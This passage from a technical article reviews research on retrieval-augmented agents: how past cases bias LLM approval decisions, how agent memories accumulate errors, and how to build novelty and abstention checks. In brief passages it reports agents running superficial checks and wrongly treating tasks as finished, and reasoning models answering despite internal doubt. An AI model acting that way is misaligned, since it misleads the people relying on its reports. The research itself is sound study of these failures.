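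The best re-ranking result, 77.3%, suggests that the language model reading the retrieved cases can often correct these mistakes. But *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models gave the same answer to a question and its negation 37% to 71% of the time. Asked what is *not* the capital of Spain, for example, a model may answer "Madrid".

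### How past decisions sway a close call

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models nearly the same job as the refund desk. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant. They kept the 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some of four attempts and denied in others. For each, they wrote three near-copies whose facts call for approval under the policy and three whose facts call for denial. The model then decided the original request with the policy and three near-copies in its prompt.

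In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that don't work but not minor inconveniences, and DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. It was then given three weaker claims, including one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. DeepSeek approved the original request in none of six attempts when these claims were labelled as denials, and every time when they were labelled as approvals.

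These are DeepSeek's approval rates over all 65 requests:

| Facts of the three past cases | Labelled "approve" | No label | Labelled "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Call for denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

Switching the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 33.6 points in the top row and 44.6 in the bottom row, an average of 39.1. The same switch would have moved the refund desk's vote by 100 points, so DeepSeek copied the labels only part of the time.

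The facts had the opposite effect. Without labels, strong past claims lowered approvals by 23.8 points compared with weak ones. Having ten minutes of hot water seems a minor problem next to a flat with no running water.

Correctly labelled precedents lowered DeepSeek's approval rate, whether they were approvals or denials. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the requests without any past cases, 40.0% with three strong claims labelled as approvals, and 32.1% with three weak claims labelled as denials. Wrong labels produced the most extreme rates, 76.7% and 6.4%, because the label and the facts then push the decision in the same direction.

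The labels mattered most when the past cases were close. In a separate experiment, switching the labels on a request's own near-copies changed approvals by 39.6 points, while doing so on the near-copies of a different request under the same policy changed them by only 6.3, which was not a detected effect. (An effect counts as detected here if its 95% interval excludes zero.)

Yao and colleagues also let a keyword search choose the cases from a store of all 780 near-copies. Changing every retrieved label from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approvals by 71.0 points, or by 25.1 points when they first removed the request's own near-copies from the store. Reversing every correct label in the store moved its decisions towards the wrong labels by 24.9 points with those near-copies included and 15.6 points without them. A stored error therefore does the most damage where the match is closest,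 which is where a similarity check gives the least warning.

The hot-water example also shows a problem with estimating a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree. DeepSeek's answers split 3 to 3 without past cases but were unanimous with either set of labels. The labels add no facts about the guest's claim, yet they would raise the model's measured confidence from the lowest possible level to the highest.

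Telling the model to be careful helped only partly. Warning it that past decisions may contain errors cut the label effect from 39.0 points to 21.8, and telling it not to rely on those decisions cut the effect to 29.1. On a set of invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

Newer and larger models reacted differently. This table gives the percentage-point change in approvals for two sets of near-copies. The second set differs from the request only in the facts relevant to the rule that makes the request a close call. An asterisk means no effect was detected.

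| Model | "Approve" labels instead of "deny" | Strong claims instead of weak ones, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 / +51.9 | −23.8 / −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* / −3.6* | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* / +2.3* | −12.8 / −25.1 |
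| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

On average, Opus, Terra and Sol did not follow the labels, and Sol moved slightly against them with one set. An average near zero can still include shifts in both directions. With the second set, for example, "approve" labels raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20. All six Claude and GPT models also reacted against the facts, Opus and Sol by about 40 points with the second set.

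This made correct precedents harmful for some of the best models. Three people judged 40 of the requests using only the policy and reached a clear answer on 39. Opus agreed with the human answers 19.7 points less often when it saw retrieved cases with correct labels than when it saw no cases, and Sol agreed 15.4 points less often. Sol had little room to improve, since it agreed with people 94.9% of the time without precedents. Opus agreed with people 12.0 points more often when every label was wrong than when every label was right. DeepSeek, which follows labels, did 23.9 points worse when they were wrong.

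Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the reaction against the facts. The model may treat anything the approved claims have and the new request lacks as a reason for denial, even if the policy doesn't require it. Or strong claims may raise the model's standard, as a brilliant job applicant makes the next one look ordinary. If DeepSeek were drawing sensible distinctions, one might expect a smaller effect for requests that people would approve. The effect was about the same for those requests (24.6 points) as for ones people would deny (25.0), but this doesn't settle which explanation is right.

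These results come from an artificial setting. Each decision was a single call to a model, the requests and near-copies were written for the study, and the store contained only near-copies, whereas real case bases rarely hold three near-copies of every query. The requests were also close calls for DeepSeek in particular, so the other models might respond differently to requests that are close calls for them. Even for DeepSeek, only 24 of the 65 requests stayed between 25% and 75% approval over 34 further attempts, although the label effect was similar for those (35.1 points) and the rest (41.5 points). For 35 of the 40 requests that people judged, the policy doesn't directly decide the answer, so the "human answer" to those requests is an agreed opinion.

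The study doesn't test a change of rules either. With a 14-day limit in the prompt, a return at day 21 is clearly too late, and a good model may well ignore the old approvals. But if the prompt omits the new limit, the model has only the old approvals to go on, and a model that follows labels will probably approve the return.

### How errors build up in an agent's memory

An agent that stores its own decisions will later retrieve its mistakes too. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicts a safe path for a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a network. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well out of date.

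One study found that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's new output tends to resemble the old output. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Whether this tendency helps depends on what the agent stores.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
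| Tasks that a language model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks whose output matches the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The health-records agent that stored everything ended up with 2,411 records and had a lower success rate than one that kept only its original 100.

Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the correct path in place of each stored one to see how much of the harm came from copied errors. Performance improved immediately. The performance gap between the uncorrected and corrected memories widened during the run for agents that stored everything and for those that stored whatever a language model approved.

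Storing more records also makes close matches easier to find. An agent that judged its competence by how closely new cases match past ones would therefore rate itself as increasingly competent, even as copied errors lowered its success rate. The same thing happens when the refund desk fills its empty region with copied denials, except that here the copies measurably lowered performance.

Some records misled the agents even though they looked relevant. Xiong and colleagues tracked the results each time an agent retrieved a record, and deleted any record that had been retrieved often enough and had a poor average result. When they judged results against the correct answers, this raised success by 3.8 points on health records, 0.9 on driving and 4.3 on network attacks. When a language model judged the results, success rose by 0.7 points on health records but fell by 3.0 on driving and 7.6 on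 network attacks. The method depends on accurate feedback, and an agent at work seldom has the correct answers to compare with.

Many newer agents also store rules and summaries drawn from their experience. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a bad rule can return after it is deleted. The rule affects what the agent does, the agent stores a record of what it did, and a later summary of that record produces the rule again. The researchers found links between old and new rules that fit this account but don't prove it.

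The harm from stored rules seems to depend on the model. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent using Llama-4-Scout succeeded 29.3% of the time without memory and 7.2% with ExpeL, a method that extracts general lessons from past attempts. With Gemma-4-31B, the same method raised success from 72.7% to 96.7%. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose storing only what happened and how it turned out, writing fresh guidance for each new task, then discarding it. This approach had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. It also lets the agent reconsider whether a lesson applies, though errors can still return through the stored records.

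Detailed procedures pose a different risk, because an agent can follow them without checking whether they fit the task. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a living thing in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. It retrieved a procedure for a goal that sounded similar but was the opposite, followed it exactly, and scored −100. An agent with no memory solved the task. To prevent such errors, *STRATA* links each procedure to its opposite, so that retrieving one also brings up a warning about the other. This works only if the model follows the warning. The links raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 89.8 when people placed them, and to 96.7 when a program placed them by rule.

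General advice is usually safer, but it can mislead too. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent fails with its memory but solves without it. In one example, the agent's memory contained the advice to "interpret bulb behavior with caution". The agent tested a circuit, got a correct negative reading, and then spent the rest of the game looking for a fault that wasn't there.

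Memories can also make an agent misjudge whether it has succeeded. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined programming tasks that agents solved without memories from other kinds of task but failed when given those memories. One of the three main causes was false confidence from memories about how to check code. The agents ran superficial checks that had worked on other tasks, took the results as proof that they had finished, and missed requirements of the current task.

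## Building a novelty check for retrieval-augmented agents

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that works in steps and is given retrieved documents or past experience. A novelty check runs between retrieval and reuse and determines whether the agent should reuse what it found, look for more information, or pass the problem to someone else. The check needs several tests because a query can be outside the agent's competence for several unrelated reasons.

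| Test | Failure it can catch | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest case | No close case exists | Tested, and strong for queries on other subjects |
| Agreement among neighbours | Close cases disagree | Tested on spam filters and standard datasets |
| Each case's record of reuse | A case has stopped giving right answers | Tested on edited facts and on code |
| Comparison of differences | A near-copy has one decisive change | Partly tested, in caches |
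| Age and source | A case predates a change, or copies an unchecked answer | Tested where the system gets notice of changes, otherwise a proposal |
| Sufficiency of the material | Information is missing | Tested on question answering |

The studies below tested these parts separately. Putting all six into one check is a proposal drawn from case-based research.

### The referral rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, a referral costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected cost of giving it is 10 × (1 − *p*). Answering makes sense only when this is no more than the cost of a referral:

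10 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, so p ≥ 0.9

In general, the cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a referral to the cost of an error. If the person who takes the referrals is wrong 2% of the time, the cost of a referral rises from 1 to 1.2 and the cut-off falls from 0.9 to 0.88. Different mistakes can also have different cut-offs. A shop that can easily reverse a wrongful refusal might set the cost of that mistake at 4. Its refund desk could then deny a request at 75% confidence but would still need 90% to approve one.

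The rule needs a real probability, and most confidence scores aren't one. Turning a score into a probability requires checked answers. An agent that is right exactly 90% of the time would get 29 answers in a row correct about 5% of the time, so it takes roughly 29 checked answers without a mistake to support a claim that an agent is above the 90% cut-off. The refund desk has four unanimous votes in leave-one-out testing, and all four are correct, but coin flips would also get four out of four right one time in 16.

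Agents often have another option, which is to ignore the memory and work the problem out again. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, give a rule for this. (This isn't the Zhou who led the *Memento* study.) If fresh reasoning takes *m* steps and is right with probability *a*, and an error costs as much as *L* steps, then reusing a memory in one step pays only if its reliability is above

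a − (m − 1) / L

If fresh reasoning takes five steps and is right 90% of the time, and an error adds 20 steps, a memory is worth using if it is right more than 70% of the time. The threshold is lower here because fresh reasoning takes several steps and can also be wrong.

### Distance to the nearest case

Setting a distance limit by hand is guesswork. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, set it from data, with a false-alarm rate that the developer chooses:

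1. Gather queries that the document collection can answer.
2. Record how similar each one is to its closest document.
3. For a new query, count the known queries whose closest document was less similar than the new query's is. Divide by the number of known queries plus one to get a p-value.
4. Flag the new query if the p-value is at or below the chosen rate, such as 5%.

They tried this on 18 medical textbooks and a collection of biomedical abstracts, using seven ways to score a query's distance from the documents. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a score places a random unanswerable query farther from the documents than a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For queries on distant subjects, many of the seven scores had an AUROC above 0.99 on both collections. No single score was best in every case, and an embedding model that was good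 at finding relevant documents was not necessarily good at detecting unanswerable queries.

The refund desk can use its eight records as the known queries. Only the record at day 90 is further from its nearest neighbour than day 65 is, so day 65 gets a p-value of 1/9. A 5% test would not flag day 65 as novel, because one isolated record makes a wide gap look ordinary. Days 31 and 21 both get 8/9, the highest possible value.

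Test results for a novelty check depend heavily on which queries the study counts as novel. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 16 subject areas, drawing most of the novel queries for each area from the others. For a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines, they also used attacks written by GPT-4o and hostile messages that 4chan users had sent to the real chatbot. Some of the 4chan messages were answerable, so the researchers labeled a sample of 201 by hand. Their simple detectors were competitive with asking a language model to judge each query, and were faster and cheaper.

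These results are useful for keeping a vaccine chatbot on topic, but they give no reason to expect that a distance test will detect a vaccine question whose answer changed last week. Li and colleagues' second test, which compares a whole batch of recent queries with earlier ones, has the same limit.

### Thresholds learned for each stored answer

A *semantic cache* stores a language model's answers and reuses an answer when a new prompt is similar enough to the original one. It is a case-based system with no adaptation, so its mistakes show what happens when similarity alone determines whether an answer is reused. For example, "How do I pause my subscription?" and "How do I cancel my subscription?" are very similar but need different answers.

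vCache, a method from 2025, replaces the single similarity threshold with one for each stored answer. It keeps a record of how similar each later prompt was and whether the stored answer would have been right for it. Once it has at least four such observations, it fits a curve to them and estimates how similar a prompt must be for reuse to be safe. It allows a margin for uncertainty, and sometimes generates a fresh answer anyway to collect another observation.

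In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) reimplemented vCache and compared it with fixed thresholds on 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 search queries. The table applies the referral rule to their figures, with a penalty of 1 for a fresh answer and 10 for a wrong one. "Wrong" is the share of served answers that were wrong.

| Rule | Chatbot prompts: served / wrong | Cost per 100 | Search queries: served / wrong | Cost per 100 |
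|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.80 | 99.7% / 11% | 114 | 85.6% / 40% | 357 |
| Similarity of 0.97 | 72.8% / 7% | 79 | 28.1% / 17% | 119 |
| Similarity of 0.99 | 36.1% / 7% | 91 | 10.9% / 13% | 103 |
| vCache, 1% error target | 1.2% / 2% | 99 | 0.8% / 15% | 100 |
| vCache, 7% error target | 3.6% / 6% | 98 | 3.1% / 22% | 104 |
| Never reuse an answer | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |

A threshold of 0.97 cuts the cost by about a fifth on the chatbot prompts, but for the search queries, no option in the table is better than having no cache.

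But that second conclusion depends on unreliable labels. People who checked pairs with similarities between 0.97 and 0.99 found that about 80% of those labelled as wrong were reusable. If that holds for the search queries, only about 7% of the answers served at 0.97 were actually wrong, the cost falls to about 92, and the cache is worth having.

vCache stayed well below its error targets but served almost nothing. Similar prompts tend to match different stored copies of the same answer, so few copies ever collect four observations. Its target is also easy to misread, because it counts errors as a share of all requests, including those the cache didn't serve. On a set of questions from the website Quora, with a 1% target, it served 0.12% of requests and was wrong on 0.09%. It met its target comfortably while three quarters of the answers it served were wrong, at least according to the labels.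 Someone applying the referral rule needs the error rate among the answers the system actually gives.

### Comparing the differences

Similarity compares the new question with a stored one. A more direct test is to check whether the stored *answer* fits the new question. Xin and Abouelseoud did this for prompts with similarities from 0.80 to 0.97. The cache served anything above that range and rejected anything below it.

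With a perfect judge, the cache could have served 21 more of every 100 chatbot prompts and 28 more of every 100 search queries at the same error rate. A small ready-made model, with its cut-off chosen on earlier data, gained only 0.9 to 3.1 points on the chatbot prompts and did worse than a plain similarity threshold in five of six search settings. Larger ready-made models were no better. These models probably fall short because they learn to judge whether a passage is relevant to a question, and a relevant passage can still be the wrong answer. For example, instructions for cancelling a subscription are relevant to someone who wants to pause one.

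The small model did much better when trained on labelled pairs from each dataset's own grey zone. It beat the similarity threshold in all 18 settings across three datasets, by up to 6.9 points on the chatbot prompts and 2.3 on the search queries. It could tolerate errors in about 30% of its training labels. Each check takes about 33 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run on every doubtful query.

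But the trained judge is also built from past cases and can go out of date as they do. In customer-support messages to the American telecoms company Comcast, the share of grey-zone answers that were reusable rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% later. The untrained model was the better judge there, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.68 after training. A simple monitor on that share raised an alarm about 60% of the way through the later period, and raised none on a stream of messages to Amazon, where the share was stable. The monitor needs a steady supply of labels.

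Simple rules for spotting decisive differences are less promising. One rule, suggested to Xin and Abouelseoud, is that a cache should refuse to match prompts with different main verbs. This would separate "pause" from "cancel", but not "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio". Among pairs with matching verbs, the judge was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the chatbot prompts it was clearly worse, because the rule had removed the easy pairs and left the hard ones.

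We propose adapting this test for agents by having a language model list the differences between the query and the retrieved case, then identify which ones matter under the current rules. The second step is important because Yao and colleagues' results suggest that models may treat any difference from an approved case as grounds for denial.

### The record of each case

A case that has worked many times deserves more trust than an untried one. Many agent memories score their entries in some way. ExpeL, for example, starts each lesson at 2 points, adds one for each vote in favour, subtracts one for each vote against, and deletes the lesson when its score reaches zero.

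Zhou, Rong and colleagues show that such counters are slow to respond to change, because a memory gains points while it is right and is dropped only after losing them all. Suppose the refund desk's approval at day 20 had given 30 right answers before the shop cut its limit. Under ExpeL's rule, it would have 32 points, and the desk would make 32 wrongful payments before dropping it.

Counting successes and failures equally is the other mistake. Take a memory that fails 5% of the time when it is sound and 25% of the time once it is out of date. A failure is five times as likely from the outdated memory, and a success is 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27 times, as likely from the sound one. The weight of each as evidence is the logarithm of that ratio:

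failure: ln 5 ≈ 1.61, success: ln 1.27 ≈ 0.24

One failure should therefore weigh as much as about seven successes. The suspicion score rises by 7 with each failure and falls by 1 with each success, but never drops below zero, so old successes can't build up and offset later failures. If the desk retired a case at 28 points, it would retire the approval at day 20 after four failures in a row.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues tested this on five open models that answered questions over a set of facts while the researchers edited the facts. About half of the outdated memories were still in use at the end under counters like ExpeL's, compared with 2% under the weighted score. Their full method also makes each memory earn its place. At first the agent reasons afresh and only checks what the memory would have said, and it starts to rely on the memory once the evidence is strong enough. Given the same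 information, the counters served 7 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as this method, and 35 to 73 times as many on programming tasks. (The comparison gave the counters one vote for every verified use, which is tidier than how they work in practice.)

All of this depends on verified outcomes, and rarely used cases have few. By Zhou, Rong and colleagues' formula, it takes about 21 checked uses to establish that a memory is 95% reliable rather than 75%, with a 5% risk of being wrong. If every use is checked and the facts change at random about once a year, a case that comes up weekly will have fewer than 21 checks since the last change for a third of its uses. For a case that comes up monthly, the figure is 83%. A record of reuse is therefore a good test for common problems but nearly useless for rare ones, which are the most likely to be novel.

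An agent can sometimes get feedback before the task is over. Hatalis and colleagues propose that it record what it expects at each step and stop to explain any mismatch. They cite a case-based program that did this in a multi-agent game and outperformed programs that only replanned. For a language-model agent reusing an old plan, this warning would come late, but still before the final result.

### Age and source

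Only a test that uses outside information about a rule change can catch it before anyone makes a mistake. The simplest such test involves storing the version of the rules that applied to each case and comparing it with the version now in force. A case's age alone is a poor substitute, because the rules may have changed since yesterday or stayed the same for ten years.

There is some evidence that this works. When Zhou, Rong and colleagues' system received a notice of each edit and discarded the memories that edit affected, it gave no outdated answers. In practice, some notices go missing, and the system then needs the record of failures as a backup. Adding the weighted score cut outdated answers to between a twelfth and a ninth of their level with notices alone.

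The proposal for agents also includes recording where each case came from, which would expose the refund desk's chain of copied denials. A case with no date or source should fail the check too, or the least documented cases will pass most easily.

### Does the material suffice?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies the retrieved material as a whole. The material is sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A program can apply this definition when a query arrives, because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

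Referring every query that fails the check would be a mistake, because the models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the material was insufficient, partly from what they had learned in training and partly by guessing between a few options. Joren and colleagues combined the label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, using a small statistical model to predict errors. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions it did answer, the share of correct answers was 2% to 10% higher than with the model's estimate alone, though on one combination of model and dataset there was no difference.

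Under this definition, material can be sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong. That's unavoidable in a test run without the correct answer, but it means the test can't detect an outdated case. For example, three approvals are sufficient to answer "approve" at day 21, even if they are outdated.

### Letting the model decide

The evidence is discouraging for the simpler approach of telling the agent to say when it doesn't know, because retrieval itself seems to make models abstain less often. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved material and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%.

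*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, some depend on events after the model's training, and some leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks about a dose. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched people's 88% of the time.

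Results for the 20 models ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. An instruction listing the situations that call for abstention did help.

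Those models are old now, but newer ones have a related problem. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. A model that could tell when no option was correct would abstain far more often the second time. Abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for only two models. When the correct answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Abstention rates seem to depend much more on the model than on whether the correct answer is available.

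The uncertainty an agent reports is probably worth including as one more signal. But if a developer relies on it alone, the referral rate will change with every new model, for reasons that have little to do with the case base.

### The three refund requests

The results below for the refund desk's three requests use an 8-day distance limit and records labeled with the refund limit that applied. The desk retrieves only past decisions, and nobody has checked any of its answers yet.

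| Test | Day 65 | Day 31 | Day 21, limit now 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest record within 8 days | **Fails** (24) | Passes (3) | Passes (1) |
| All three neighbours agree | Passes | **Fails** (2 to 1) | Passes |
| Good record of reuse | No data | No data | No data |
| No decisive difference in the facts | Unclear | Unclear | Passes |
| Decided under the current limit | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |
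| Records suffice to answer | Passes | **Fails** (they conflict) | Passes |

If the desk refers every request that clearly fails at least one test, it refers all three, for a total penalty of 3. Answering all three gives a penalty of 10, because the desk gets day 21 wrong. A check with only the distance and agreement tests would give a penalty of 12, which is worse than having no check, because it refers the two requests the desk would have got right and answers the one it gets wrong. These three requests are invented, so they can't show how often this happens, but it can happen with any check that uses only similarity.

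An agent can also respond in ways other than referral, and knowing which test failed usually helps it choose a better one. At day 21, the desk could look up the current refund policy and deny the request itself. At day 31, it could do the same or ask the manager where the limit is. At day 65, where the only problem is that the cases are far away, an agent could reason from the policy without using any cases.

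If every test can veto an answer, adding tests causes the check to flag more good queries. Six tests that each wrongly flag 5% of good queries, independently of one another, will together flag 26% of them. The alternative is to feed the results into a statistical model that learns a weight for each test, as Joren and colleagues did with two signals. This works for failures that appear in the training data. But if the rules have never changed in that data, the model would learn to ignore which version of the rules applies. So it seems best to learn the weights for distance, agreement and sufficiency, and to keep a mismatch in the rules as a veto.

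### A safe default

Sometimes the check leaves the system with no usable case, so it needs a default action. *Assessing Classification Accuracy in the Revision Stage* (Méndez, González and colleagues, 2007) describes a spam filter that returns a "null solution" when it retrieves too few similar emails, and delivers the message as legitimate mail.

Treating an email unlike any stored one as legitimate is a sensible default, because an extra spam email wastes a few seconds, while a lost job offer may matter a great deal. Méndez and colleagues note that a null solution like this doesn't suit many other domains. Even in spam filtering, a spammer who writes something unlike any stored email will get through.

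The refund desk has no such harmless answer. Approving by default gives money away, and denying by default breaks the shop's promise to some customers, so the desk has to refer cases by default. For an agent, whether a default is harmless depends on the action. Searching for more information is usually safe, while sending a payment or deleting a file isn't.

Whatever the default is, developers have to build it in deliberately. A language model that receives no cases will still write a fluent answer from its training, and a search that always returns the top four cases will do so even when none is a close match. The fix can be simple. One of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' detectors classes a new query as out of domain if it finds no known query within a set radius.

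### A fair test

Suppose a check catches 99% of queries on distant subjects and 10% of near-copies with a decisive change. On a test set with nine distant queries for every near-copy, it catches 90% of the novel queries. With the proportions reversed, it catches 19%. A single detection rate therefore means very little, and a fair test should report at least these groups separately:

- **Ordinary queries** that the cases do cover, including paraphrases. Without these, a check that refers everything would get full marks.
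- **Far queries** on subjects the case base doesn't contain.
- **Queries with their support removed.** *Know Or Not* (2025) takes a question that the knowledge base can answer, deletes the entry that answers it, and sees whether the model answers anyway.
- **Near-copies with one decisive change**, such as "pause" for "cancel" or a sale item for an ordinary one. Each should come with a partner that differs just as much in wording but has the same answer, and the system should pass only if it handles both correctly.
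- **Rule changes over time.** The queries should arrive in order, with some changes announced and others not. The figure to report is how many wrong answers the system gives between the change and the point where it starts to refer. The test should also include harmless changes, such as a new refund form, to count false alarms.

People need to check the labels for the near-copies, because the cache study shows how misleading automatic labels can be when two queries are almost identical. Benchmarks such as *AgentAbstain* (2026) test whether agents hold back when they should not act, but developers still need near-copies and rule changes from their own case base.

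The main result should be a curve of the error rate among answered queries against the share answered, because the best setting depends on how bad an error is compared with a referral. Suppose one check answers 90 of 100 queries and gets 5% of those wrong, while another answers 60 and gets 1% wrong, and both refer the rest. If an error is as bad as 10 referrals, the total harm is equivalent to 55 referrals for the first check and 46 for the second, so the second is better. If an error is as bad as 5 referrals, the totals are 32.5 and 43, so the first is better. Referring every query gives a total of 100 in both cases.

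The curve also needs baselines for comparison. The obvious one is a plain similarity threshold on the same queries, which is harder to beat than it looks, as Xin and Abouelseoud found with their ready-made judge. Another is an agent with no memory.

Finally, the developer should choose every cut-off on earlier queries and measure the results on later ones. The largest gain from Xin and Abouelseoud's trained judge on search queries was 4.5 points when they picked the best cut-off after seeing the results, but only 2.3 points when they picked it in advance.
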